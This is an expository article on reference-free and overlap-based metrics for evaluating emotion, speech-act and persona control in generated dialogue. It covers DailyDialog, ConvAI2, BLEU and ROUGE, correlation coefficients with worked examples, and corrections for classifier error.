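# Automatic metrics for attribute control in generated dialogue that need no reference answer, and their agreement with human judgement

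## Dialogue attributes, requests and the scores that check them

Controllable dialogue generation is the task of writing a conversational reply that has a specified property. The property may be an emotion, a speech act (what an utterance does, such as asking or informing), a style, or a fact about the character who is speaking. The task has uses in counselling chatbots, game characters and tutoring systems. The reply must continue the conversation sensibly and also have the specified property, so an evaluation has to check both.

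The context is the conversation so far, and the reply is what the model writes next. An attribute is a property of the reply, such as its emotion or speech act. The request is the value, or combination of values, that the model must express, such as "happiness" or "happiness and a question". In *Seen to Unseen*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write the task as $p(r \mid d, a_1, b_2, \ldots)$, the probability of a reply $r$ given the dialogue history $d$ and one value for each attribute. Here $a_1$ might be the emotion "happiness" and $b_2$ the speech act "question".

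Systems differ a good deal in how they receive the request. With a current large language model, the user can write it in the prompt. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, instead combine the language model's probability for each next word with a classifier's estimate that the reply so far has the attribute, and they adjust the balance between the two at every word. Evaluators can check the finished reply without considering how the request was made, but they can't assume that the request succeeded. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, put personality traits into prompts and found that the personality in the resulting dialogue also depended on the role and the style of expression that the prompt assigned.

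People are the obvious judges of whether a reply meets its request, but human evaluation is expensive and slow. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) observe in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* that researchers usually save it for the final comparison. During development, they want a score after every change to a model. A program can compute one, and the score is useful to the extent that it agrees with human judgement.

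### A running example

Suppose the context is a single message, "I finally passed my driving test," and the request is for a reply that expresses happiness and asks a question. A person writes, "That's fantastic! Where will you drive first?" This human-written reply is the reference answer, which can serve as a standard of comparison for other replies to the same context. Three models then produce three replies.

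| Reply | Text | Happy? | Question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Wow, congratulations! When was it?" | yes | yes |
| B | "Congratulations, that is wonderful news." | yes | no |
| C | "That's where you will drive first." | no | no |

Reply A meets every requirement of the request but shares no words with the reference answer. Reply C is a strange thing to say and is neither happy nor a question, even though all its words come from the reference answer. Replies to good news tend to sound happy anyway, so reply A's happy tone does not establish control. Control would require the system's replies to change when the request changes.

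A request can specify a fact about the speaker, such as "I like to skate" in a conversation about hobbies. Reply D is "I was out on the ice all morning", and reply E is "I hate to skate". E repeats three of the four words in the request but contradicts it. D never mentions skating, yet most readers would assume the speaker skates. Someone who had been ice fishing could also say this, so two careful people might disagree about whether D meets the request.

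### DailyDialog and ConvAI2

Most of the requests in this literature come from datasets of conversations between people. Two of them matter most here.

Li, Su and colleagues (2017), in *DailyDialog*, collected 13,118 short two-person dialogues from websites where learners of English practise conversation. The dialogues average about eight turns, and an utterance has about fifteen words. Three annotators gave every utterance one speech act and one emotion. The four speech acts are:

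- inform, for statements and other utterances that provide information;
- question, when the speaker wants to know something;
- directive, which covers requests, instructions and suggestions, and also accepting or rejecting an offer;
- commissive, which covers accepting or rejecting a request or suggestion, and also making an offer.

Each utterance gets a single act, so one like reply A, which congratulates and then asks a question, has to go into one class or the other.

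DailyDialog's emotion labels are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus a seventh, "other", which Li and colleagues meant for emotions outside the six. Later work treats this seventh category as the absence of emotion. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022), for example, lists the same 85,572 utterances under "No Emotion". They make up 83.1% of the data. Happiness accounts for another 12.5% and fear for only 0.17%, so there are very few human examples for testing whether a model can express fear on request. Researchers who use DailyDialog for controlled generation, including Shin, Kim and Ko, commonly drop the seventh category.

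ConvAI2 concerns the speaker's persona. It grew out of Persona-Chat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They first asked crowdworkers to invent characters and describe each in five short sentences, along the lines of "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." They then paired up other workers, gave each one a character, and told them to chat and get to know each other. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, turned the dataset into a public competition with a new hidden test set. Papers differ slightly on the length of a persona. Dinan and colleagues give at least five sentences, *Exploiting Persona Information for Diverse Generation of Conversational Responses* (2019) gives at least four, and Zeng and colleagues give four or five.

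Zhang and colleagues worried from the start that a model could do well by matching words, because people who receive a persona tend to repeat its wording. So they had another group of workers rewrite the personas without reusing the original words. "I am on a diet now" became "I need to lose weight". Some rewrites go beyond paraphrase. For example, "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", which is a different fact that might well appear in the same person's persona. Reply D is related to "I like to skate" in roughly the same way.

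### Levels of granularity

Attribute requests differ in granularity, or how specifically they state the attribute. Zeng and colleagues use "coarse-grained discrete" for category labels, such as happiness, and "fine-grained continuous" for persona sentences, such as "I like to skate." "Continuous" is a slightly odd word here because nobody places the sentences on a numerical scale, but the set of possible sentences is unlimited.

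Persona sentences can be combined in far more ways than emotion and speech-act labels. Six emotions and four speech acts allow 24 combinations, of which Zeng and colleagues used 18 for training and 6 for testing. Their version of ConvAI2 has 11,566 combinations of persona sentences in the training set and another 873 in the test set. A developer can train a model to recognise each of six emotions from examples, but not each possible sentence about a person, so a check on persona has to work for sentences that its builders never saw. This problem led Zeng and colleagues to propose MAE (Multiple Attribute Evaluation), a single metric for both labels and sentences.

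A third level of attribute belongs to the whole dialogue. Dinan and colleagues concluded from their competition that people care about the balance between questions asked and questions answered over a conversation. A score that rates one reply at a time cannot measure this balance. The question in Reply A is fine on its own, for example, but a partner who ended every turn with a question would soon seem to be interrogating the other person.

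Persona requests are more complicated because a good reply need not express everything in them. "Happiness and a question" is an instruction to show both in the next reply, whereas a persona of five sentences reads more like background, and a good reply may use one of them or none. In one ConvAI2 case that Zeng and colleagues print, the request consists of five sentences, including "I like to skate", and the human-written reply expresses two. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) centres its evaluation on this issue, treating a persona fact as appropriate when the partner's last utterance touches on its topic and as better left out otherwise. By that standard, bringing up skating in response to "I finally passed my driving test" makes the reply worse, even though the attribute is plainly present.

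### What "reference-free" means

Yeh and colleagues describe a dialogue metric as a function that takes a context, a model's reply and a human reference answer and returns a score. They call the metric reference-free if the context and the reply are enough to compute it. Checking an attribute needs one more input, because nobody can tell whether reply B succeeds without knowing what the request was. A reference-free metric for attribute control is therefore a score of the form

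$$s = f(\text{context}, \text{request}, \text{reply}).$$

A reference-free metric does not have to use all three. For example, it can look for signs of happiness in the reply alone and compare the result with the request.

The argument for doing without a reference answer is that a message can have many good replies. "Where will you drive first?" and "When was it?" are both good questions to ask a new driver, and a single reference answer contains only one. Collecting several references per context helps somewhat, but Yeh and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect enough to cover the possible replies.

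A reference-free metric needs no reference answer when it scores a reply, but its developers may still need labelled data to build it. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *CTRLEval* that most reference-free metrics are supervised, meaning that their developers trained them on human labels or ratings, or on human-written texts set against negative samples. Shin, Kim and Ko, for instance, check emotion and speech act with two classifiers that they trained on annotators' labels from DailyDialog. These classifiers can then score reply A without a reference answer.

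| | Trained on human labels or ratings | No such training |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a reference answer to score a reply | ADEM, a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings | BLEU, which counts shared word sequences |
| Needs no reference answer | A classifier trained on DailyDialog's emotion labels | CTRLEval, which uses a pretrained model's probabilities as they stand |

A metric trained on labelled data reproduces the data's categories and its annotators' habits, and Ke and colleagues warn that it may fit one dataset closely and work poorly on another. An untrained metric avoids that risk, but its scores depend on what the pretrained model associates with a word like "happiness".

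Scores for single replies also have to be combined into a score for the whole system. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, define "control effectiveness" as the percentage of texts that a given measure identifies as showing the desired attribute. Despite its name, this score only averages whether the attribute is present, and it depends entirely on the measure used.

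### Coefficients of agreement

Researchers usually judge a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same replies, using correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to +1. They also need to know how well the human raters agree with one another, so they use chance-corrected coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Invented numbers for four replies are enough to illustrate all of these coefficients.

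| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating for happiness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Metric score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rater X: is it happy? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rater Y: is it happy? | no | no | no | yes |

Pearson's coefficient ($r$) measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. For each reply, we multiply the human rating's difference from the average human rating by the metric score's difference from the average metric score. These products sum to 1.3. Dividing by $\sqrt{5 \times 0.5}$, where 5 and 0.5 are the two sums of squared differences, gives $r = 1.3/\sqrt{2.5} \approx 0.82$.

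Spearman's coefficient ($\rho$) is the same calculation on ranks, as *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) explains. The metric ranks the replies 1, 3, 2, 4 and the raters rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, so $\rho = 0.80$. Kendall's coefficient ($\tau$) compares how the metric and the raters order each pair of replies. Four replies make six pairs. The metric and the raters agree on the order of five and disagree on one, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

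If the metric had swapped its scores for replies 2 and 3, its order would match the human order exactly and both $\rho$ and $\tau$ would equal 1. Pearson's $r$ would rise only to 0.89, because the jump to 1.0 on the last reply would still keep the relationship from being linear. Human ratings on a short scale often produce ties, as do scores from language models told to answer with a whole number. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, use $\tau_b$, a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties.

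Each of these coefficients can apply to single replies or to whole systems. A response-level correlation pairs the metric's score with the human rating for every reply. A system-level correlation pairs each system's average metric score with its average human rating, so comparing five systems gives five pairs of numbers.

Raters X and Y agree on three replies out of four, or 75%, but some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from how often each rater gives each answer. X answers "yes" half the time and Y a quarter of the time, so if they answered at random in those proportions, they would both say "yes" with probability 0.125 and both say "no" with probability 0.375. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$.

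Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The raters disagree on a quarter of the replies, so the observed disagreement is 0.25. The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from their eight, three "yes" and five "no", differ, which is $30/56$, or about 0.54. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.25/0.54 \approx 0.53$. Unlike the basic form of kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3.

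Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal for emotion labels. Two annotators who assigned DailyDialog's seven categories at random, each in proportion to the dataset's own counts, would agree on about 71% of utterances because one category is so common. Li and colleagues report a single agreement figure of 78.9% and name no coefficient, so it is hard to tell how much of that agreement exceeds chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, favour weighted coefficients like alpha for many annotation tasks, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret.

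## Word overlap with a reference answer

The simplest automatic way to score a reply is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. The best-known such metric is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Bleu* (2002). Dialogue researchers adopted it about a decade later. Papers on controllable dialogue still report BLEU or a related metric beside their attribute scores, usually to measure text quality. Researchers developed reference-free metrics largely because word overlap works badly for dialogue.

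### How BLEU works

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU starts from the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in the reply},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference})}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in the reply}}$$

The sums are over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the reply. Taking the minimum is called clipping. The reference contains "where" only once, so the reply "Where, where, where?" has a $p_1$ of 1/3, whereas without clipping it would be 1.

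A one-word reply, "Where?", would still get a perfect $p_1$. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which depends on the reply's length $c$ and the reference's length $r$:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU-}N = BP \times (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

In the running example, the reference answer is "That's fantastic! Where will you drive first?" This has seven words if we ignore case and punctuation and treat "that's" as one word. Reply C, "That's where you will drive first", has six words, all of which occur in the reference, so $p_1 = 6/6$. Only one of its five word pairs, "drive first", occurs there, so $p_2 = 1/5$. The brevity penalty is $e^{1 - 7/6} \approx 0.85$. This gives

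$$\text{BLEU-1} \approx 0.85 \times 1 = 0.85, \qquad \text{BLEU-2} \approx 0.85 \times \sqrt{1 \times 1/5} \approx 0.38.$$

Replies A and B share no word with the reference, so both score 0, although A is the only one of the three that meets the request.

These numbers depend on details that have nothing to do with meaning. If the program splits "that's" into "that" and "'s", as many do, reply C's BLEU-2 rises from 0.38 to 0.50 and reply B's BLEU-1 rises from 0 to 0.11. BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are both 0 for reply C, however many single words match, because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, avoid such zeros by adding up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. To score each reply separately, people use "smoothing", which replaces the zeros with small positive values.

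Different programs smooth in different ways, so BLEU scores from different papers are often not comparable. Zeng and colleagues mention in a footnote that their BLEU scores look low because they follow the calculation in ParlAI, a dialogue research toolkit. Smoothing also makes the versions of BLEU that count longer word sequences less informative than they look. When Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, computed BLEU-4 for single replies, only four scored above one billionth. They concluded that BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 were noisy, scaled-down copies of BLEU-2, and recommended BLEU-2 to anyone who still wants to use BLEU for dialogue.

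### METEOR and ROUGE

METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie (2005) also designed for translation, pairs up single words in the two texts. The paired words can be identical, two forms of one word, such as "drive" and "driving", or synonyms. METEOR combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's words that are paired with a word in the reply, and it lowers the score when the paired words come in a different order. Reply C loses some of its score because its six matched words fall into five separate runs. Reply B can now get some credit because "wonderful" and "fantastic" are synonyms, but Reply A still gets none.

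*ROUGE* (2004) describes a set of measures for evaluating summaries, which count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with a reference. They emphasize recall, because a summary should contain what the reference summary contains. ROUGE-1 uses single words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For reply C this sequence is "that's where you drive first", which is five of the reply's six words and five of the reference's seven. The harmonic mean of 5/6 and 5/7 is 0.77, so ROUGE-L gives reply C an even higher score than BLEU-2 does.

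### The argument against overlap

The objection to using overlap as a test of attributes has three premises:

1. A context has many good replies.
2. People can express an attribute in many different words.
3. A reference answer has only one combination of attribute values, so it is the wrong standard for a request that asks for another.

If all three premises hold, the amount of word overlap does not show whether a reply met the request. But some premises are less certain than others, and one often does not apply to the benchmarks researchers use.

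Good evidence shows that a dialogue context has many good replies. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, had crowdworkers write four more replies to each of 6,740 contexts from DailyDialog's test set. Other workers judged a sample and rated 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. Gupta and colleagues also scored human-written replies against the single original reference, as they would a system's. These replies averaged a BLEU-2 of 0.051, below three of the four dialogue models compared, the best of which scored 0.066. The models were small neural networks from the 2010s, known for giving dull answers, so BLEU-2 was plainly penalising people for choosing a different good reply.

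Contexts differ in how many replies they allow. Gupta and colleagues point out that "Would you like to dance?" allows fewer than "What did you do yesterday?" Liu and colleagues similarly expect BLEU to do better in systems where one component decides what to communicate and another only puts it into words, but they did not test this.

The same attribute can be expressed in different words. Replies A and B and the reference are all happy, but the only happy word that any two of them share is "congratulations". Shared words can also raise the score of a poor reply. In one of Liu and colleagues' Twitter examples, someone has "never felt more sad", and the reference answer offers to listen. People gave a model's reply, "i know, i'm just so happy for you", a low rating, but BLEU-1 and metrics that compare word vectors scored it much higher. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shared word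 "i" and to the similarity between the vectors for "happy" and "welcome".

The case against word overlap is weaker for speech acts than for emotions, because English questions have recognisable markers, such as a question mark or an opening like "do you". Liu and colleagues found that removing punctuation and very common words lowered BLEU-2's Pearson correlation with human ratings on Twitter from 0.39 to 0.13. They take this as a sign that BLEU depends on features that do not affect meaning. That interpretation is reasonable when judging a reply's general quality, but punctuation and common words often make an utterance a question.

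An example illustrates the third premise. Suppose the context is still "I finally passed my driving test", but the request is now for a statement that expresses surprise. A model that ignores the request and produces the reference answer word for word gets the maximum BLEU score of 1, while "Wow, I never thought they would let you pass" meets the request but scores close to 0.

In practice, this mismatch often does not arise. Zeng and colleagues build their DailyDialog benchmark by using an utterance as the reference answer and its emotion and speech-act labels as the request, so the reference meets the request whenever the annotators labelled it correctly. Overlap and attribute accuracy can then rise together, because the labels hint at the reference's wording. For example, a model given the label "question" is more likely to begin with "where" or "do you". The labels no longer provide this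 hint when a researcher keeps the context but changes the request, which is the obvious way to test control.

### How well overlap matches human ratings of quality

Word-overlap metrics earned their reputation in translation. In one experiment by Papineni and colleagues, twenty people rated English translations of fifty Chinese sentences by three programs and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with their ratings was 0.99 for the judges who spoke only English and 0.96 for those whose native language was Chinese. Five translators is a small sample, and including humans alongside programs from 2002 makes the ranking easier. Still, BLEU also did well on translations from Arabic, French and Spanish. A source sentence determines most of what its translation should say, whereas a message like "I finally passed my driving test" leaves the content of the reply almost entirely open.

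Liu and colleagues carried out the best-known test on dialogue, using one dataset of casual Twitter conversations and one of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 contexts from each dataset and showed raters five replies to each context: a random utterance, the outputs of three models, and a reply by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale of 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues dropped two of them for low agreement with the rest. On Twitter, the Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.36 for BLEU-2 and 0.12 for ROUGE-L. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. When Liu and colleagues split the raters into two groups at random, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95, so disagreement among raters does not explain the metrics' low correlations.

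BLEU scores in the study also depended strongly on length. Average BLEU-1 was 0.17 for replies close in length to the reference and 0.10 for the others, while the average human rating hardly differed (2.66 and 2.57). With only 100 replies per dataset, the uncertainty around each correlation coefficient is about ±0.2, so the Ubuntu results are compatible with a weak correlation but not a strong one.

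A metric that does poorly on single replies might still rank whole systems correctly, because errors can average out. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, tested this with ten dialogue systems. Five people rated each system's replies to 56 contexts, and the averages gave a human ranking of the systems. Two random groups of annotators produced rankings that correlated at 0.87. BLEU-2 correlated with the human ranking at 0.085, METEOR at 0.073 and BLEU-1 at −0.36. ROUGE-L was the best overlap metric, at 0.35. With only ten systems, a coefficient must reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, so BLEU-1 probably does not rank systems backwards and ROUGE-L may not work at all. The systems were variants of three architectures, which makes them harder to rank than a mixture of programs and human translators,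 but the two groups of annotators still ranked them similarly.

The table gives Spearman coefficients from both studies and those Gupta and colleagues obtained on 500 replies to DailyDialog contexts, with one reference and with five.

| | Twitter replies | Ubuntu replies | DailyDialog replies, one reference | DailyDialog replies, five references | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.16 | −0.36 |
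| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Two groups of people | 0.95 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.87 |

Raters in all three studies judged how appropriate a reply was, not whether it showed a requested emotion or speech act, so the studies do not directly measure how well word overlap detects attributes. They do undermine the usual reason for reporting BLEU beside an attribute score, which is that BLEU measures text quality.

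### Overlap and attribute accuracy in the same experiments

Papers on controllable dialogue often report both word overlap and attribute accuracy, the percentage of replies in which a trained classifier finds the requested value. Zeng and colleagues report both for nine systems, tested on combinations of emotion and speech act that were absent from the training data. BLEU-2, the overlap measure, is on a scale of 0 to 100 here.

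| System | Emotion accuracy | Speech-act accuracy | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCon | 52.79 | 29.44 | 0.42 |
| FUDGE | 60.10 | 27.21 | 1.13 |
| PPLM | 51.57 | 33.60 | 1.34 |
| DialoGPT | 50.36 | 27.82 | 1.58 |
| Prompt tuning | 57.06 | 30.36 | 7.36 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.74 | 35.66 | 10.19 |
| CatPrompt | 60.91 | 36.75 | 11.17 |
| CTRL | 67.34 | 33.50 | 11.42 |
| DCG | 70.66 | 38.98 | 14.16 |

FUDGE uses a classifier to adjust a language model's word choices as it writes. CatPrompt puts trained vectors in front of the model's input, one set for each attribute. Their emotion accuracy is nearly the same, at 60.10% and 60.91%, but CatPrompt's BLEU-2 is almost ten times as high. Anyone who used BLEU-2 to judge whether the replies had the right emotion would see a huge difference where the classifier finds almost none. (CatPrompt is better on speech acts, by about nine and a half points.)

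Across all nine systems, BLEU-2 agrees with attribute accuracy better than this pair suggests, with a Spearman correlation of 0.78 for emotion and 0.75 for speech act. DCG, Zeng and colleagues' own system, comes first in every column. Such agreement is expected when the requested attributes are copied from the reference's labels, but training probably explains a large part of it too. The five systems with the highest BLEU-2 all learned from DailyDialog's replies, so they picked up the dataset's typical phrases along with its attributes. Among the four systems with a BLEU-2 below 2, the correlation between BLEU-2 and emotion accuracy is −0.8. That is only four systems, but it suggests that the overall correlation doesn't come from BLEU's ability to detect the requested emotion.

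A change to a single system is more informative. DCG's task-oriented prompt helps the model with the general task of replying and contains no information about the requested attributes. When Zeng and colleagues removed it, BLEU-2 fell by more than half, from 14.16 to 6.74. Emotion accuracy fell only from 70.66% to 66.80%, and speech-act accuracy rose from 38.98% to 41.83%.

Shin and colleagues provide a second set of comparisons, using ROUGE-1. They tested three ways of steering DialoGPT, a small dialogue model, each with and without their ECO method. Across the six versions, speech-act accuracy ranged from 41.07% to 71.56%, while ROUGE-1 ranged only from 9.21 to 10.46. Adding ECO to FUDGE raised accuracy by more than five points but did not change ROUGE-1. For emotion, the most accurate version had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 (8.82) than DialoGPT with no control (9.00).

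Replacing the language model had a much larger effect on overlap. With DialoGPT, Director, the most accurate of the three steering methods, had an emotion accuracy of 79.94% and a ROUGE-1 of 8.83. With Llama 2, which is about forty times as large, its ROUGE-1 rose to 15.95 and its emotion accuracy fell slightly, to 75.43%. By comparison, a thirty-point gain in speech-act accuracy came with a change of about one point in ROUGE-1.

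Attribute accuracy depends on a classifier that can itself be wrong, so a disagreement between accuracy and overlap does not prove that overlap is at fault. As a separate check, Shin and colleagues had three expert evaluators rate the replies of Director with and without ECO, on ten contexts for each attribute value. On a scale of 1 to 5, ECO raised the average rating for showing the requested emotion from 2.82 to 3.19, and the rating for being sensible from 2.75 to 3.15. On the full test set, ROUGE-1 went from 8.83 to 8.82. The human sample is small, but ROUGE-1 did not reflect either of the improvements that the evaluators found.

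### The case for keeping references

Gupta and colleagues scored each reply against the closest of five references instead of a single one, and every metric they tried agreed better with human judgement. BLEU-2's Spearman correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21 and its Pearson correlation from 0.18 to 0.29. Human replies also moved to the top of the BLEU-2 ranking, averaging 0.164 against 0.106 for the best model.

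In one of their examples, a restaurant customer asks for the bill, and the model answers, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." The original reference is "ok, how was everything?", so the reply's BLEU-2 is only 0.03, although the human raters gave it full marks. With new references that include "i'll be right back with it", the score rises to 0.33.

The improvement slows after three to five references and levels off at around eight. A handful of references therefore gives most of the available benefit, which makes the remedy more practical than Yeh and colleagues suggest when they call it infeasible to cover the space of possible replies. But the benefit is modest, because a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is still weak, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that extra references also raise the scores of dull replies.

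Extra references can make word overlap a worse measure of attribute control. Gupta and colleagues asked their workers for varied replies but didn't specify an emotion or speech act. If someone adds "Congratulations, that is great news" to the references for the driving-test message, reply B will get a high score even though it doesn't ask a question. To prevent this, every reference would have to meet the request. With four to eight references for each of DailyDialog's 24 combinations of emotion and speech act, workers would have to write 96 to 192 replies to a single message. Many would be absurd, such as a frightened promise in answer to good news. Nobody could write references for every possible persona sentence.

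Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *RADE*, defend references on different grounds. They argue that reference-free metrics are unstable across kinds of conversation and may give higher scores to replies from models similar to their own. They tested several such metrics on three sets of human-rated replies, from casual chat, empathetic conversations and persona-based conversations. GRADE, a reference-free metric trained on DailyDialog, had Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.49 on casual chat and 0.55 on empathetic conversations, but its correlation on persona-based conversations was close to zero (−0.03).

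RADE is a neural network that takes the context, a reference answer and the reply as input, and predicts a quality score for both the reference and the reply. The reply need not resemble the reference and can score higher than it. Shi and colleagues first trained the network on about 54,000 rated examples from various kinds of dialogue. Its correlations on the three sets were then 0.47, 0.65 and 0.39. Further training on ratings collected for each set raised them to 0.60, 0.86 and 0.47. The correlations for BLEU-2, which used the same references, were 0.20, 0.06 and 0.06.

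RADE is clearly the more stable metric in this comparison, but the reference may not be the reason. In their ablation study, Shi and colleagues removed two training objectives to see what each contributed, but they never removed the reference. Their raters also saw the reference and its score while rating each reply, so their judgements may include a comparison that a reference-free metric cannot reproduce. On a separate benchmark of persona conversations, where RADE had no such advantage, its correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.50 for USL-H, a reference-free metric.

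RADE also has no separate input for a request. The persona ratings cover whether the reply fits the given personality, but Shi and colleagues merge this with relevance, fluency and engagingness into one overall score. To make RADE check for "happiness and a question", a developer would have to add the request to the input and collect new ratings of whether replies meet it.

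## Category labels checked by a trained classifier

DailyDialog contains thousands of utterances labelled "happiness" or "question", enough to train a classifier that recognises both in new text. Papers on controllable dialogue usually check category labels this way, in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on utterances that people have labelled.
2. Run it on the reply that the system generated for each request in a test set.
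3. Report the share of replies to which the classifier assigns the requested label.

The result is the attribute accuracy that papers print beside BLEU or ROUGE:

$$\text{attribute accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,C(r_i) = a_i\,]$$

Here $a_i$ is the requested value, $r_i$ is the reply, $C(r_i)$ is the classifier's label for the reply, and the bracket is 1 if $C(r_i)$ matches $a_i$ and 0 otherwise.

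In a recent example, Shin and colleagues built two DailyDialog classifiers, which they call evaluators, from RoBERTa, a pretrained model that turns text into numbers a classifier can use. On held-out human utterances, the emotion evaluator was right 89.66% of the time and the speech-act evaluator 80.60%.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 74% of DailyDialog's utterances are labelled "happiness" once the "no emotion" category is excluded. A program that always answered "happiness" would therefore be about 74% accurate. Fear accounts for only about 1% of utterances, so an evaluator that missed all of them would lose about one percentage point of accuracy, yet it would be useless for checking whether a response expresses fear when asked to.

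For speech acts, a system that met every request would score only about 81% if the evaluator made as many mistakes on its replies as on human ones. The best version that Shin and colleagues tested scored 71.56%, about 9 points below that. Some of the evaluator's mistakes are unavoidable because it must assign a single act even to a mixed utterance like reply A ("Wow, congratulations! When was it?"). If it chooses "inform", it counts a reply that meets the request as a failure.

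A system can also raise its attribute accuracy by writing worse replies. The methods Shin and colleagues compared have a setting for how strongly the attribute influences each word, and turning it up eventually makes the grammar worse as accuracy improves. They therefore adjusted each method until its grammar score matched the uncontrolled model's before comparing accuracies.

### How classifier errors change the score

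Working out how a classifier's mistakes will affect a system's score requires its sensitivity and specificity, not just its overall accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of replies with the requested attribute that the classifier recognises. Specificity is the share of replies without the attribute that it correctly rejects.

Suppose a fraction $\theta$ of a system's replies really are happy. The classifier counts a reply as happy in two cases: the reply is happy and the classifier recognises it, or the reply isn't happy and the classifier wrongly accepts it. Adding the two gives the observed rate $p$:

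$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for happy replies overestimates how many there are in both of these cases. If 40% of the replies are happy, it labels $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ of them as happy. If 60% are happy, it labels $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.62$ as happy. A real difference of 20 points between two systems therefore shrinks to 14.

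Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$p = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

The first bracket, known as Youden's $J$, is 0.7 here, so every true difference appears at 70% of its size. A system with no happy replies would score 20%, and one with only happy replies would score 90%. The errors cancel out only when $\theta$ is two thirds. The score is too high below that value and too low above it.

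Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The observed 48% becomes $(0.48 - 0.2)/0.7 = 0.40$, and 62% becomes 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for any yes-or-no check.

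Sensitivity and specificity have to come from human-labelled replies. Small samples make them uncertain, and dividing by $J$ magnifies the uncertainty. With the rates above, 1,286 test replies and 100 human-labelled replies of each kind, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a corrected score of 60% a margin of about 8 points either way. That margin is larger than ECO's improvements in attribute accuracy on single attributes, which ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points. Comparing two systems is easier if the classifier has the same error rates on both, because the observed gap then only has to be divided by 0.7.

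The correction is harder for emotions because there are six of them. The classifier has a separate sensitivity for each, and its specificity for "happiness" depends on which emotions the failed replies express instead, since surprise is more likely than anger to be mistaken for happiness. A careful evaluator would make the correction separately for each requested emotion. Doing this for fear would require far more frightened replies than DailyDialog contains.

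### Human text and generated text

Developers normally measure a classifier's error rates on human-written text, as Shin and colleagues did. The correction for these errors still works if generated replies are happy more or less often than the human ones, because sensitivity depends only on the happy replies and specificity only on the unhappy ones. It fails if generated happy replies differ from human-written ones in ways that make them easier or harder for the classifier to recognise.

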